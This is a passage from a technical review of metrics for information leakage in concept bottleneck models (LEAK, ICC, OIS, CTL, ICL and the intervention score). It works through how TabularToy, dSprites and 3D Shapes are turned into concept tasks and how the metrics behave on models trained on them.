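| Mixtures of all 16 true concepts | mixing weight λ of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.59, 0.58, 0.60, 0.58 |

LEAK was close to zero for the concepts without leakage and fell as noise hid the planted label. This is better evidence than exists for most leakage metrics. LEAK did not score noisy concepts as leaky, whereas OIS would.

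The third row, though, shows that LEAK depends on how few units are enough to read the leak as well as on how much information leaks in total. The noise is independent across units, so an ideal classifier can average it out. With all 16 units, it would identify the task label almost every time at a variance of 1 and in 97.7% of cases at a variance of 4. The leak in the bottleneck as a whole therefore barely changes, yet LEAK falls by 40%, because a classifier with only a few units can average out less of the noise.

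In the mixture row, LEAK hardly changes with λ. Debole and colleagues expected this, since even a small λ spreads label information across the units. But all four settings are heavily mixed, so the test doesn't show how LEAK responds to mild mixing. The learned concepts are λOc + (1 − λ)c, where O is a random matrix whose entries have variance 5. On average, other concepts supply 84% of a unit's variance at λ = 0.25 and 94% at λ = 1.

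On trained models, LEAK is hard to separate from task performance. Across 25 models trained on CUB, it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the F1 score for species. Debole and colleagues attribute this to models using leaked information to improve their predictions. LEAK's definition would produce some of the correlation anyway, because a model whose concepts predict the species poorly has small or negative gaps, as they warn. For example, LaBo had a LEAK of only 0.01 on CUB, but its F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.69 for an ordinary CBM.

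The individual gaps can be more informative than their average. The task on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, was to predict gender from 39 other attributes. Every model still had a positive gap when the classifiers used all the concepts, whereas the last gap in the three-concept example was 0. The CelebA models therefore leaked information that a linear classifier could not get from the full set of true labels.

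### Irrelevant Concept Contribution

*Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) uses "leakage" for cases where relevant information does not support a model's decision. Its metric, Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC), concerns what contributes to that decision. LEAK instead trains new classifiers and does not use the model's own head.

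Schoen and colleagues call ICC the first metric to quantify leakage in CBMs directly, although Debole and colleagues had released LEAK six months earlier. Schoen and colleagues used ICC to compare bottleneck architectures, training strategies and decision processes, and their abstract doesn't mention testing it on leakage of known size. Such comparisons can rank models but can't show that the ranking is correct when nobody knows how much each model leaks.

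They also report state-of-the-art image classification using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision, which they say makes the decision process relevant by design. But relevant concepts can leak too, as fur and tail do in the animal classifier, and removing irrelevant concepts would not prevent that leakage.

### Concepts that are informative only in combination

The main weakness of the irrelevant-concept test is that a concept can be uncorrelated with the task label on its own and still be informative when combined with another, as in the earlier cases where y is c1 XOR c2. An evaluator who checked those two concepts one at a time would set the baseline at 50%. A leak-free model with a non-linear head would reach 100%, so the evaluator would wrongly report 50 points of leakage.

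The remedy is to train a flexible classifier on all the true concepts at once and use its accuracy as the baseline. With two binary concepts, counting how often each task label occurs in each of the four combinations is enough. With dozens of concepts, the classifier may fail to find a complicated rule, which would make the baseline too low and overstate the leak.

LEAK uses several true concepts at once, but its linear classifier gets at most three of the four XOR combinations right, or 75%, so the baseline is too low even with the complete concept set. If a third unit copies y, the last gap is positive, although the true concepts together already determine everything the model has encoded. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that the concept set is incomplete.

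LEAK can also understate a leak. Suppose y is c2 XOR z, where z is a hidden bit that the first unit outputs in place of its own concept. The true concepts carry no information about y, but the two learned concepts determine it, so the leak is a full bit. However, a linear classifier on the learned concepts again gets at most 75% right.

The simulated data of Debole and colleagues has neither problem, because its task label follows a linear rule. Changing that rule to the XOR of the signs of two concepts would test both problems. Running LEAK with a non-linear classifier on the same data would then show how much of the error comes from the SVM. Mahinpei and colleagues' seven-feature toy data, the origin of TabularToy, has a milder rule than XOR. It requires at least two of three concepts to be present, so each concept is informative by itself.

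## How TabularToy, dSprites and 3D Shapes are built into concept tasks

In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on TabularToy and two sets of generated images, dSprites and 3D Shapes. A program produces every sample from generative factors such as shape, size or colour, and fixed rules determine the concepts and the task label from those factors. An evaluator can therefore calculate how much information about the label the true concepts contain and how much a leak could add. A network has to learn the concepts from the input, unlike in the tests with hand-built or Gaussian scores.

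### TabularToy

The program makes each sample in four steps:

1. It draws three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, from a joint normal distribution with mean zero and a covariance of δ between every pair.
2. It computes seven input features: w + sin w and w + cos w for each of the three numbers w, and the sum of the three squares.
3. It marks concept j as present if zj is positive.
4. It sets the task label y to 1 if at least two concepts are present, and to 0 otherwise.

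For example, if the three numbers are 1.2, −0.5 and 0.8, the concepts are 1, 0 and 1, and the label is 1. The network receives only the seven features. The first two, 2.13 and 1.56, are computed from 1.2.

Mahinpei and colleagues designed the original version of TabularToy with three independent numbers, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added the parameter δ. Both versions have 2,000 training samples and 1,000 test samples. OIS trains its probes on 800 of the test samples and scores them on the other 200. With 200 samples, the AUC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.04, compared with about 0.02 in the test on hand-built scores.

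Six of the seven input features are invertible, although both papers describe the input functions as non-invertible. These six have the form w + sin w or w + cos w, which always increases with w, so each feature determines the number it was computed from. Only the sum of squares is non-invertible. The input therefore always determines the concepts. For example, concept 1 is present whenever z1 + sin z1 is positive, which a network can check with a single threshold. If an experimenter removes the third concept from the bottleneck, the input still contains everything about z3, and a model can leak all of it.

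### How much can leak about the TabularToy label

The label is the majority value of the three concepts. If the concepts are independent and the first is present, the label is 1 unless both of the others are absent, so it is 1 in three cases out of four. A 3:1 split has 0.81 bits of entropy and the label alone has 1 bit of entropy, so I(c1; y) is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

Two concepts together provide 0.5 bits of information about the label. Half the time they agree, which determines the label, and otherwise the third concept determines it. The best possible accuracy without the third concept is therefore 75%, because the label is known in half of the cases and can be guessed correctly in half of the rest. The missing 0.5 bits are the most a model can leak about the label, as measured by I(y; ĉ | c).

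A positive δ makes the concepts agree more often. The table gives original calculations for a variance of 1, with the third concept removed in the last two columns:

| δ | Two concepts agree | I(c1; y) (bits) | Best accuracy from c1 and c2 | Most that can leak about y (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.19 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.26 | 79% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.35 | 83% | 0.33 |
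| 0.9 | 86% | 0.63 | 93% | 0.14 |

A leakage score that falls as δ rises may therefore be correct, because there is less left to leak. The variance matters too. Mahinpei and colleagues used a variance of 4, at which a covariance of 0.25 would be a correlation of only 0.06, the best accuracy would be 76%, and the ceiling would be 0.48 bits.

The ceiling also depends on the metric. At δ = 0.25, a unit for the first concept that encodes the whole task label has a CTL of 0.74, because CTL subtracts only the 0.26 bits of information about the task in that concept's own label. The conditional measure subtracts the information about the task in both remaining concepts, so it can't exceed 0.42.

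The third concept also contains information irrelevant to the label. At δ = 0.25, it has 0.97 bits of entropy given the other two, but it affects the label only when those two disagree. A model could leak the 0.55 bits that don't affect the label without improving its predictions or changing the conditional measure.

A mistake in the maximum accuracy possible without leakage would distort any estimate of leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network on the first two true concepts and measured the expected 75% accuracy. This is the correct maximum, because the third concept matters in half of the cases and a guess at it is right half the time. They argued that the maximum was about 83%, since two of the three concepts are known and a guess at the third is right half the time, but this wrongly assumes that the third matters in only a third of cases. Their CBM with two concepts exceeded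 90% accuracy at low values of λ, the weight of the concept loss, which is at least 15 points above the correct maximum but only 7 above the mistaken one.

A trained model's accuracy provides a lower bound on its leakage, as in the digit experiment, although the construction doesn't determine the exact amount. A model with 90% accuracy on independent concepts is right in at least 80% of the cases where the two concepts disagree, even if all its errors occur there. This requires at least 0.28 bits of information about the label in those cases, or 0.14 bits averaged over all inputs. The model therefore leaks between 0.14 and 0.50 bits about the label, and a metric that estimates the conditional measure should return a value in that range.

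### Turning image factors into concepts and labels

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released *dSprites*, a dataset of 737,280 black-and-white images, each 64 by 64 pixels and showing a single shape. They made it as a "unit test" of disentanglement, to check how well unsupervised models recover the factors behind an image. Every combination of values for five factors appears exactly once, with no added noise. The official list includes colour as a sixth factor, but it is always white.

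*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) contains 480,000 colour images of the same size, again with every combination of factor values appearing exactly once. Each image shows an object in a simple room. Kim and Mnih had used the dataset in *Disentangling by Factorising* to assess disentanglement.

Neither dataset has concepts or a classification task of its own. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues created one binary concept per factor by dividing its values into two groups:

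| Dataset | Factor | Values | Concept is present for |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | c1: shape | square, ellipse, heart | square or ellipse |
| dSprites | c2: scale | 6 sizes | the 3 smallest |
| dSprites | c3: rotation | 40 angles over a full turn | the first 20 |
| dSprites | c4: horizontal position | 32 positions | the first 16 |
| dSprites | c5: vertical position | 32 positions | the first 16 |
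| 3D Shapes | c1, c2, c3: floor, wall and object colour | 10 hues each | the first 5 |
| 3D Shapes | c4: scale | 8 sizes | the 4 smallest |
| 3D Shapes | c5: shape | 4 shapes | the first 2 |
| 3D Shapes | c6: orientation | 15 angles from −30° to 30° | the first 7 |

In both tasks, the shape concept decides which other concepts determine the label. For a square or an ellipse in dSprites, the label is the binary number formed by c2 and c4, which gives labels 0 to 3. For a heart, the label is 4 plus the binary number formed by c3 and c5, which gives labels 4 to 7. For example, a small square (c2 = 1) in the first half of the horizontal range (c4 = 1) has label 3, whatever its rotation or height. In 3D Shapes, the three colour concepts give labels 0 to 7 if c5 is present, and scale and orientation give labels 8 to 11 if it is absent.

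### Making the image concepts depend on one another

A whole number controls how many pairs of neighbouring factors depend on each other. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call it λ, but we follow later work and call it γ to avoid confusion with the weight of the concept loss. At γ = 0, all factors are independent. At γ = 1, the second factor depends on the first; at γ = 2, the third also depends on the second; and so on, up to γ = 4 for dSprites and γ = 5 for 3D Shapes.

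For dSprites with γ = 1, the program gives each shape its own random set of three sizes. It draws the sets for squares and ellipses from the four smallest sizes. The formula for hearts is meant to favour larger sizes, but with only six sizes, rounding down makes it include all of them. Squares and ellipses are therefore small in 75% of images on average, and hearts in 50%.

These are averages over random draws, and a dataset contains only one draw. For example, if squares get sizes 1, 2 and 4, ellipses get 1, 3 and 4, and hearts get 2, 3 and 5, then two thirds of the images of every shape are small, and the shape and scale concepts are uncorrelated even though γ is 1. By direct count, this happens in about a quarter of draws. Individual draws stay closer to the averages for factors with more values, such as the 40 angles, where the two averages are 67% and 35%.

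γ gives the number of dependencies but not their strength, whereas δ sets the same correlation for every pair in TabularToy. An evaluator should report the correlations among the concept labels alongside γ, and use several draws.

A higher γ also changes which images appear. To keep the number of images constant, the program looks at each factor after the first and, if it doesn't yet depend on another factor, keeps only every other value. If it starts with the first value, only two of the four shapes in 3D Shapes appear at γ = 0. In dSprites, it keeps sizes 1, 3 and 5, so "small" is true in two thirds of the images instead of half. A difference in scores between γ = 0 and the maximum γ may therefore come partly from these changes.

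The stated size of the 3D Shapes task, about 16,000 images, matches this rule. For dSprites, the rule gives 3 × 3 × 20 × 16 × 16 = 46,080 images, but the stated size is about 32,000. A dSprites dataset rebuilt from the paper's description alone may therefore differ from the original.

### Removing a concept from the image tasks

The effect of a missing concept depends on its role in the label. These calculations use the full datasets, where the factors are independent:

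| Dataset | Missing concept | Best accuracy from the other concepts | Most that can leak about y (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape | 67% | 0.92 |
| dSprites | scale or horizontal position | 67% | 0.67 |
| dSprites | rotation or vertical position | 83% | 0.33 |
| 3D Shapes | shape | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3D Shapes | scale or any one colour | 75% | 0.50 |
| 3D Shapes | orientation | 77% | 0.50 |

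Removing either shape or scale from the dSprites concepts limits the best accuracy to 67%, but the maximum possible leakage differs by a quarter of a bit. Without shape, guessing "not a heart" is right two thirds of the time, and 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the label remain. Without scale, squares and ellipses are equally likely to have either label, while the labels of hearts stay certain, so the average uncertainty is 0.67 bits. A leakage metric should therefore distinguish between two models that both rise from 67% to 100% accuracy but leak different amounts.

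### Labels that a linear head can't compute

With the complete concept set, a linear head can solve all three tasks. In TabularToy, it adds up the concepts and checks whether the total is at least 2. In the image tasks, it can give much higher scores to the labels that match the shape concept and use the remaining concepts to choose among those labels. These tasks therefore don't test leakage caused by the head being too simple.

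Suppose the TabularToy label were instead 1 when an odd number of the three concepts is present. A linear head could then classify at most 75% of samples correctly from the true concepts, even though together they determine the label. Joint training would reward leakage that helped the head classify the remaining samples.

As in case A, where the label was c1 XOR c2, the conditional measure would stay at 0 and CTL would detect the leak. Removing one concept from this task would raise the conditional measure's ceiling from 0 to 1 bit, twice the ceiling for the majority label.

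### An ambiguous concept in dSprites

Most concepts in these datasets are easy to determine from the input, but rotation in dSprites is hard to determine unless the shape is a heart. A square or an ellipse looks the same after half a turn, so its image hardly shows whether the angle was among the first 20 or the last 20. The 40 angles don't line up exactly after half a turn, so small pixel differences remain, which a network might memorise. This doesn't reduce task accuracy, because the label uses rotation only for hearts.

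Leakage scores do suffer. A unit that reports its uncertainty correctly would give about 0.5 for squares and ellipses and close to 0 or 1 for hearts. A probe could then tell from the rotation score alone whether the shape is a heart, with an AUC of 1 instead of the oracle's 0.5. The same score would predict rotation with an AUC of 0.78 instead of 1. If everything else were perfect, OIS would be

(2/5) × √(0.5² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.22

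which is close to what OIS returned for the hand-built impure set. By the definition of leakage, the unit does leak information about shape, but the cause is the choice of concept and not the training method. An evaluator can see how much of the score comes from this effect by recomputing OIS without the rotation unit.

### What these datasets leave out

The labels contain no annotation error because the program computes them. Suppose instead that an annotator got the third TabularToy concept wrong in 10% of samples, with all three concepts independent and in the bottleneck. The annotated concepts would then leave 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the task label. A model that predicts every true concept perfectly removes that uncertainty, so the conditional measure gives a leakage of 0.23 bits. An experimenter could add label errors at a known rate to test whether a metric penalises a model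 for being more accurate than its annotators.

The images are also far less varied than photographs, with one object each and no clutter or partial occlusion, but they still contain much more information than their concepts describe. Identifying one dSprites image among 737,280 takes 19.5 bits, and the five concept labels supply 4.9 of them. Most of the remaining information is the object's exact position, angle and size. A unit for "first half of the horizontal range" could encode the exact column, which the five main metrics would miss for the same reason they miss the unrelated bit in case C. Nobody has a complete list of such factors for bird photographs, but these datasets record every factor value, so an evaluator could train a probe to detect this kind of leak.

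The three tasks also have only 3, 5 and 6 concepts, so OIS needs 9, 25 and 36 probes on the learned concepts. It needs 12,544 for CUB, which has 112 concepts. These tasks can't show how well a metric works on a set that large, where one leaking unit barely changes the score and estimation errors add up.

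## Metrics tested on models trained on TabularToy, dSprites and 3D Shapes

The main evidence for CTL and ICL comes from the paper that proposed them, in which Parisini and colleagues trained CBMs on TabularToy, dSprites and 3D Shapes. The true amount of leakage in a trained model is unknown, so they compared the scores with how each model responds to interventions. CTL and ICL separated models with nearly the same accuracy, which OIS did not do reliably. But a model can leak heavily and still respond well to interventions, so agreement with the intervention results is weaker evidence than agreement with a known amount of leakage.

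### An earlier test on TabularToy

Mahinpei and colleagues had already measured leakage in CBMs trained on the original TabularToy, whose three concepts are independent. They took the score of each unit and calculated its AUC for every concept label, without training a probe. The table gives their results for joint training with λ = 0.1, first with all three concepts and then with the third one missing:

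| Label | Unit 1 (all concepts) | Unit 2 (all concepts) | Unit 3 (all concepts) | Unit 1 (c3 missing) | Unit 2 (c3 missing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| c2 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| c3 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

An AUC of 0.75 for the missing concept is about as high as this test allows. AUC is the fraction of pairs, one sample with c3 and one without, that a unit ranks correctly. Half of these pairs have the same value of c1, and the first unit can rank all of those correctly. In the other half, c1 decides the order, because the unit ranks nearly every sample with c1 above every sample without it, and that order is right for c3 half the time. The maximum is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Both units contain almost all the information about the missing concept, and a non-linear probe could have recovered it with a much higher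 AUC.

The task results also point to leakage. The model without the third concept reached a task AUC of 0.999, while a network using the two true concepts reached 0.875. An AUC of 0.999 means that some threshold on the model's output must be right at least 97% of the time. By the same inequality as before, the model leaks at least 0.35 bits about the label, out of a possible 0.5.

The values around 0.65, which range from 0.63 to 0.67, may instead come from units that encode the task label. A unit that ranks samples first by its own concept and then by the label would have an AUC of 0.625 for each of the other two concepts, because the label is the majority value of the three. Most of the apparent leakage between concepts may therefore be a side effect of this encoding, in which case CTL and ICL would both respond to the same leak.

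These AUCs also show that OIS misses some leakage when a concept is absent. With them, the OIS formula gives 0.25 for the model with all the concepts and 0.22 for the model without the third concept, c3, although the second model has to leak to solve the task. Adding the AUCs for c3 to the second model's matrix, and rescaling so that the maximum is still 1, raises its score to 0.33.

Mahinpei and colleagues also gave the incomplete model a third unit with no assigned concept, hoping it would learn c3. Its AUC for c3 was 0.4 ± 0.4, and they concluded that it did not consistently align with the missing concept. But a standard deviation of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 means that many runs were close to one end or the other. A unit with an AUC near 0 predicts c3 as well as one with an AUC near 1, but with the sign reversed. The extra unit probably learned the missing concept in many runs, and a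 probe would have detected it because a probe can reverse the sign.

### The intervention score

Parisini and colleagues use an intervention score, S_int, as their reference. It measures how much a model's task performance drops when true values replace its learned concepts. A score of 0 means no drop, and a higher score means a larger one.

In the animal classifier, setting the fur score of every cat and dog to 1 makes the head label every dog a cat, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Setting the tail scores to 1 as well makes the head guess, and accuracy stays at 75%.

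According to Parisini and colleagues, a bad S_int score proves that a model leaks, but a model with a good score may still leak.

The first half of this rule holds when the concept set is incomplete. Once a soft CBM receives the true values of all its concepts, it can't be more accurate than the best predictor from those concepts. A model that was more accurate than that before the interventions must have used information beyond those concepts. For example, the incomplete TabularToy model's accuracy has to fall from over 90% to 75% or less.

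With a complete concept set, a model can lose accuracy when a user intervenes, even if it doesn't leak. Suppose the task label is 1 only if both of two concepts are present, and each concept's unit outputs 0.7 for "present" and 0.3 for "absent". These scores contain exactly the same information as the concept labels. They sum to 1.4 when both concepts are present and to at most 1.0 otherwise, so a linear head might set its threshold halfway between, at 1.2. If only one concept is present and a user corrects its score from 0.7 to 1, the sum becomes 1.3 and the head wrongly predicts 1. Intervening on one concept at random lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, and intervening on both restores it.

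This failure occurs only when scores are underconfident. With the threshold halfway, it disappears once "absent" scores are below 0.25 and "present" scores are above 0.75, as they usually should be for well-trained models on these three datasets. A bad S_int is therefore strong evidence of leakage here, but not proof.

The second half of the rule matters more in practice, because training can directly produce a good response to interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss term, L_int, the task loss when all concepts are set to their true values. He tested it on bird photographs with 22 of the 112 concepts. A Hybrid CBM had 500 extra units with no assigned concept, which gave its head ample information beyond the concepts. It reached 73.3% accuracy, versus 47.6% for an independently trained CBM, and responded well to interventions. Without L_int, large Hybrid CBMs barely responded to interventions.

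The same loss made an ordinary network with no bottleneck or concept loss respond to interventions. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 of its neurons with the true concept values. Such a network could score well on S_int, although nearly all of its information bypasses the concepts.

He also found that some leaky models stopped responding to interventions when the concept set was incomplete, but did not necessarily do so when it was complete. TabularToy, dSprites and 3D Shapes all have complete concept sets unless the experimenter removes a concept, so S_int may miss more leakage on them than it would on data with missing concepts.

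### Pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy

In their first test, Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy. In each pair, one model had an S_int of 0 and the other had an S_int of 0.301, 0.139 or 0.674. CTL and ICL separated the two models, but the intervals for OIS overlapped.

This is good evidence that CTL and ICL respond to leakage in trained networks. In each pair, one model almost certainly leaks, and both models are equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain the difference in their scores. The other model may also leak, because an S_int of 0 is compatible with leakage that does no damage. If it does leak, a correct metric would show a smaller gap between the two models' scores.

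OIS may have failed as much because of noise as because of what it measures. On the hand-built pure scores, which contained no leak, noise alone produced an OIS of 4.69% with 600 samples for scoring the probes. TabularToy leaves only 200 samples for this. Scaling the noise to that sample size gives an OIS of about 7% for a model with three concepts and no leak, and the value would vary between measurements. A unit that fully revealed one other concept would raise OIS to about 33%, which is easy to detect, but a leak a fifth of that size could be indistinguishable from noise.

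A program generates TabularToy, so an evaluator could draw 100,000 test samples instead of 1,000. If the OIS intervals still overlapped, the cause would be the metric rather than the sample size.

### Hard CBMs as a zero point

Every leakage metric needs to be tested on a model that should score zero. Parisini and colleagues used hard CBMs for this because their heads receive only binary values. CTL and ICL stayed near zero for these models, but OIS did not.

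Part of this result follows from the formulas, since a hard CBM without concept errors can't leak. The test is therefore informative only where the model makes concept errors. Random errors don't affect CTL or ICL, but they count as impurity in OIS, as in case D.

Networks should often mispredict the rotation concept in dSprites, because it is barely visible in images of squares and ellipses. If a network gets rotation right for hearts, guesses at random for squares and ellipses, and is perfect otherwise, the AUC of the rotation unit for its own concept is 0.67. OIS is 0.13, even though nothing leaks.

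But the network may not guess at random. If its probability for every square and ellipse falls just below 0.5, rounding turns all of them into "absent". The unit then reports "present" only for hearts at the first 20 angles, so a reported "present" reveals the shape. Original calculations for the full dataset give these scores:

| What the rotation unit does for squares and ellipses | Information about shape (bits) | Mean CTL | Mean ICL | OIS |
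|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Always reports "absent" | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

In the second row, a hard unit leaks about a third of a bit about another concept, even when the network was trained without the task label. The mean ICL hides this leakage. The ICL between the rotation and shape units is 0.41, but the other nine pairs score 0, so the mean could look close to zero on a plot. OIS is nearly the same in both rows because most of it comes from the poor prediction of rotation in both.

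A hard CBM is therefore a questionable zero-leakage baseline for concepts that are difficult to predict. True labels with a known rate of random errors would be safer, because the experimenter could ensure that the errors carry no information about the other concepts or the task.

### Do hard CBMs leak?

Researchers disagree on this question partly because they define leakage differently. Lockhart and colleagues say it happens when a model uses soft labels. Ragkousis and Parbhoo go further in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), defining it as unintended information in the soft concepts that is absent from the hard ones. If "hard" refers to the model's own rounded outputs, a hard CBM has no leakage by definition, even if its mistakes carry unintended information.

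Makonnen and colleagues say that hard concepts leak too, though less than soft ones. This fits their conditional measure, which compares the learned concepts with the true labels, because rounding can't remove information that a model has encoded in its errors.

Mahinpei and colleagues also warn that leakage "may always be an issue" whatever form the concepts take. They base this on the experiment with random concepts, in which binary values predicted parity well above chance. But those concepts were probably relevant to parity, so the binary values could predict it without containing anything beyond the concept labels. The experiment shows that a concept can be more informative than its designer expected, which is a different problem from leakage in the sense of a difference between ĉ and c.

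Parisini and colleagues exclude leakage by definition for hard CBMs with independent training. There is a good argument for this if the concern is what the head uses. In independent training, the head learns only from true concepts, so it can't learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In the dSprites example, a head trained this way would treat a wrong "absent" for rotation as a true one, not as a clue about shape.

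However, CTL and ICL don't depend on the head, so replacing it with one trained to use the mistakes would not change either score. An independently trained hard CBM can leak under the definition that these two scores implement.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes hard CBMs as imposing an "ad-hoc" information bottleneck. Rounding a unit to a binary value limits it to at most one bit of information, but doesn't guarantee that the bit describes the right concept.

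### Correlation with the intervention score

The third test is whether models with worse intervention scores also have higher leakage scores. Parisini and colleagues calculated the correlations of CTL, ICL and OIS with S_int in six synthetic settings, some with independent concepts and some with dependent ones. They write in the abstract that CTL and ICL are "strongly predictive of model behaviour under interventions" and outperform existing alternatives. The claim that ICL outperforms the alternatives is less secure, since OIS correlated better with S_int than ICL did in three of the six settings.

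That result does not show that OIS measures leakage better than ICL. S_int measures damage to the task predictions, so it would miss a leak that ICL would detect if a unit revealed another concept without harming those predictions. OIS also rises when a model predicts its concepts poorly. If weak concept supervision makes a model both less accurate on concepts and more leaky, OIS could track S_int because of the lower accuracy rather than the leakage.

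A worse metric can correlate better with an imperfect reference. Suppose four models leak 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 bits, but only the last one loses accuracy under intervention, so their S_int values are 0, 0, 0 and 0.3. A metric that measured the leaks exactly would have a correlation of 0.77 with S_int, while one that missed the two middle leaks would have a correlation of 1.

If an experimenter varies mainly λ, the weight of the concept loss, every quantity that depends on λ will correlate with every other. A stricter test would compare models that have the same λ and concept accuracy but differ in leakage for some other reason. The pairs in the first test come closer to this because the models in each pair have nearly the same accuracy.

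The correlations dropped when the concepts were dependent. One possible reason is that less can leak, as on TabularToy without the third concept, and a narrower range of leakage weakens any correlation, even for a perfect metric. The reference may also become less reliable. If two concepts usually occur together, setting one to its true value while the other stays wrong gives the head a combination it has rarely or never seen, and it may predict poorly even without leakage. The metrics may also be worse at separating leakage from real correlation, since both CTL and ICL now depend on the difference between two larger quantities. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which matters because concepts in real datasets are usually dependent.

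### Four ways to provoke a leak

Parisini and colleagues also identified conditions that cause leakage. These experiments test the scores too, because in each case we can expect more leakage for reasons that don't depend on any metric.

The first condition is weak concept supervision (a small λ). For example, the incomplete TabularToy model of Mahinpei and colleagues had a task accuracy above 90% for every λ they tried up to 0.1, but at large λ its accuracy dropped well below that of an ordinary network.

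Over-expressive outputs are another cause of leakage. A binary concept needs one bit, but a unit whose output can take many clearly distinguishable values can encode more. Logits have more usable capacity than probabilities.

Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 model classes. If leakage were as likely to fall as to rise, 14 or more increases would occur in about one in 2,000 experiments. The classes may share datasets and training settings, so they may not be fully independent, but the effect is unlikely to be chance. Removing concepts is also the condition with the clearest expected result. If the two remaining units in TabularToy encode c1 and c2 respectively, each together with the missing c3, then each has a CTL of 0.31, and the ICL between them is 0.5 because they share c3. The AUCs measured by Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that trained models come close to this pattern.

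A linear head on a non-linear task increased leakage in 7 of 9 model classes. A result at least this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 11 experiments, so the evidence is much weaker here. The mechanism is still plausible, because when a linear head can't compute the answer from the true concepts, joint training can encode the answer in the concept scores.

This last cause needs care if S_int is the reference, because changing the head alone can worsen S_int, as in the knee x-ray study by Koh and colleagues. CTL and ICL, however, can rise only if the learned concepts change.

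CTL can detect leakage from all four causes, but the conditional measure could detect only leakage caused by removing a concept. On a complete concept set, the conditional measure is always 0, so it would miss leakage from weak supervision, expressive outputs or a linear head.

### Why concept embedding models need a different approach

CTL and ICL can't be applied directly to the vectors of a concept embedding model (CEM). A CEM calculates both ĉ⁺ and ĉ⁻ from the whole input, and its design doesn't limit them to one concept. Parisini and colleagues therefore treat concepts-task leakage in CEMs as present by design, and look separately for leakage between concepts, which they also find.

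Suppose that in a CEM trained on dSprites, the vector for every concept contains a full description of the image, which takes 19.5 bits. Each vector then determines the task label, and the exact mean CTL is about 0.80. Any two vectors share all 19.5 bits, so the exact ICL is 1, its maximum. These scores would be the same whether or not the head used the extra information, so they would be little help in judging which of two CEMs is easier to interpret.

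In practice, the scores could be wrong in the opposite direction, because nearest-neighbour estimators such as KSG can miss most of the mutual information between vectors. ICL also uses entropies for normalisation, which is a problem because the standard entropy of a continuous variable can be negative and changes when the vector is rescaled.

Skirzyński and colleagues nevertheless report a CTL of 0.0982 and an ICL of 0.0240 for a CEM, from a single training run, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for an ordinary CBM. They say the scores measure the information in a "predicted concept". If that means the probability p̂, the scores are easy to estimate but leave out ĉ⁺ and ĉ⁻, which supply most of what the head receives.

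S_int avoids the estimation problem because it needs only task predictions. But CEM training includes random interventions, so the head is trained under the conditions that S_int tests, and the extra information in the vectors can survive an intervention. Espinosa Zarlenga found that CEMs responded to interventions about as well as, or better than, independently trained CBMs, which researchers usually regard as having very little leakage. We would therefore expect a CEM to have a good S_int even if every vector described the whole image.

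## Images with false background cues and masked regions

Altering the images gives an experimenter more control over what a model leaks than using a small λ or leaving out a concept, which cause leakage without determining its content. If the background reveals the class in the training images and the model becomes less accurate when the background is removed, the extra information probably came from the background. An experimenter can also change a part of the image that a concept doesn't depend on and check whether a trained model's score for that concept changes.

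### A background that gives away the class

In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added a false cue to the eight-class dSprites task. Each training image had a 75% chance of getting a background whose brightness was 0.1 times its class number, where black is 0. Most images of class 3, for example, had a dark grey background of 0.3. About a quarter of the images in each nonzero class kept a black background, and class 0 images were always black.

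The background is a strong cue. We calculate from the dataset's sampling rule that a classifier given only the background would be right for 78% of these images. Any grey background identifies the class, and class 0 makes up a third of the images with black backgrounds. On clean images, where every background is black, the same classifier would always predict class 0 and be right 11% of the time.

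Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two identical CBMs, one on the altered images and one on the originals. During training, the model trained on grey backgrounds had higher task accuracy on validation data, while concept accuracy was similar for both. On clean test images, both models still predicted the concepts with similarly high accuracy, but the model trained on grey backgrounds predicted the label poorly. Its OIS and NIS were also higher. The paper reports these results only in a bar chart without numerical values, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

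The trouble predicting the label is good evidence of a leak. The true concepts determine the label in this task, and both models predict those concepts about equally well, so concept errors are unlikely to explain the difference between the models. The head had probably learned to use small, background-dependent differences between scores, like the difference between 0.97 and 0.99 in the animal classifier.

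### When OIS and NIS can detect a colour

OIS and NIS test whether learned concepts reveal other concepts, so they can detect an encoded background colour only if the colour helps predict those concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues nevertheless suspected that the concept scores had encoded the background colour, and took the higher OIS and NIS as confirmation.

Here the background carries information about the concepts, because the class depends on them. A background of 0.3 means class 3, and every image of class 3 shows a small square or ellipse in the first half of the horizontal range. A unit for shape that also encodes the background therefore reveals scale and horizontal position. For hearts, it reveals rotation and vertical position instead.

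Suppose every image has its class background, and each unit encodes its own concept perfectly plus the background. By our own calculation, a perfect probe could then predict shape from any other concept's unit with an AUC of 1, scale and horizontal position with 0.94, and rotation and vertical position with 0.78. The oracle's AUC is 0.5 in each case, so OIS would be 0.72.

The same units could also score 0:

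- If the backgrounds were random, they would say nothing about the concepts. This is case C, where a unit carries an unrelated bit.
- Suppose the background showed whether an odd number of three independent concepts was present. A unit that encoded c1 and the background would then reveal whether c2 and c3 were equal, but not the value of either, so OIS would miss it.
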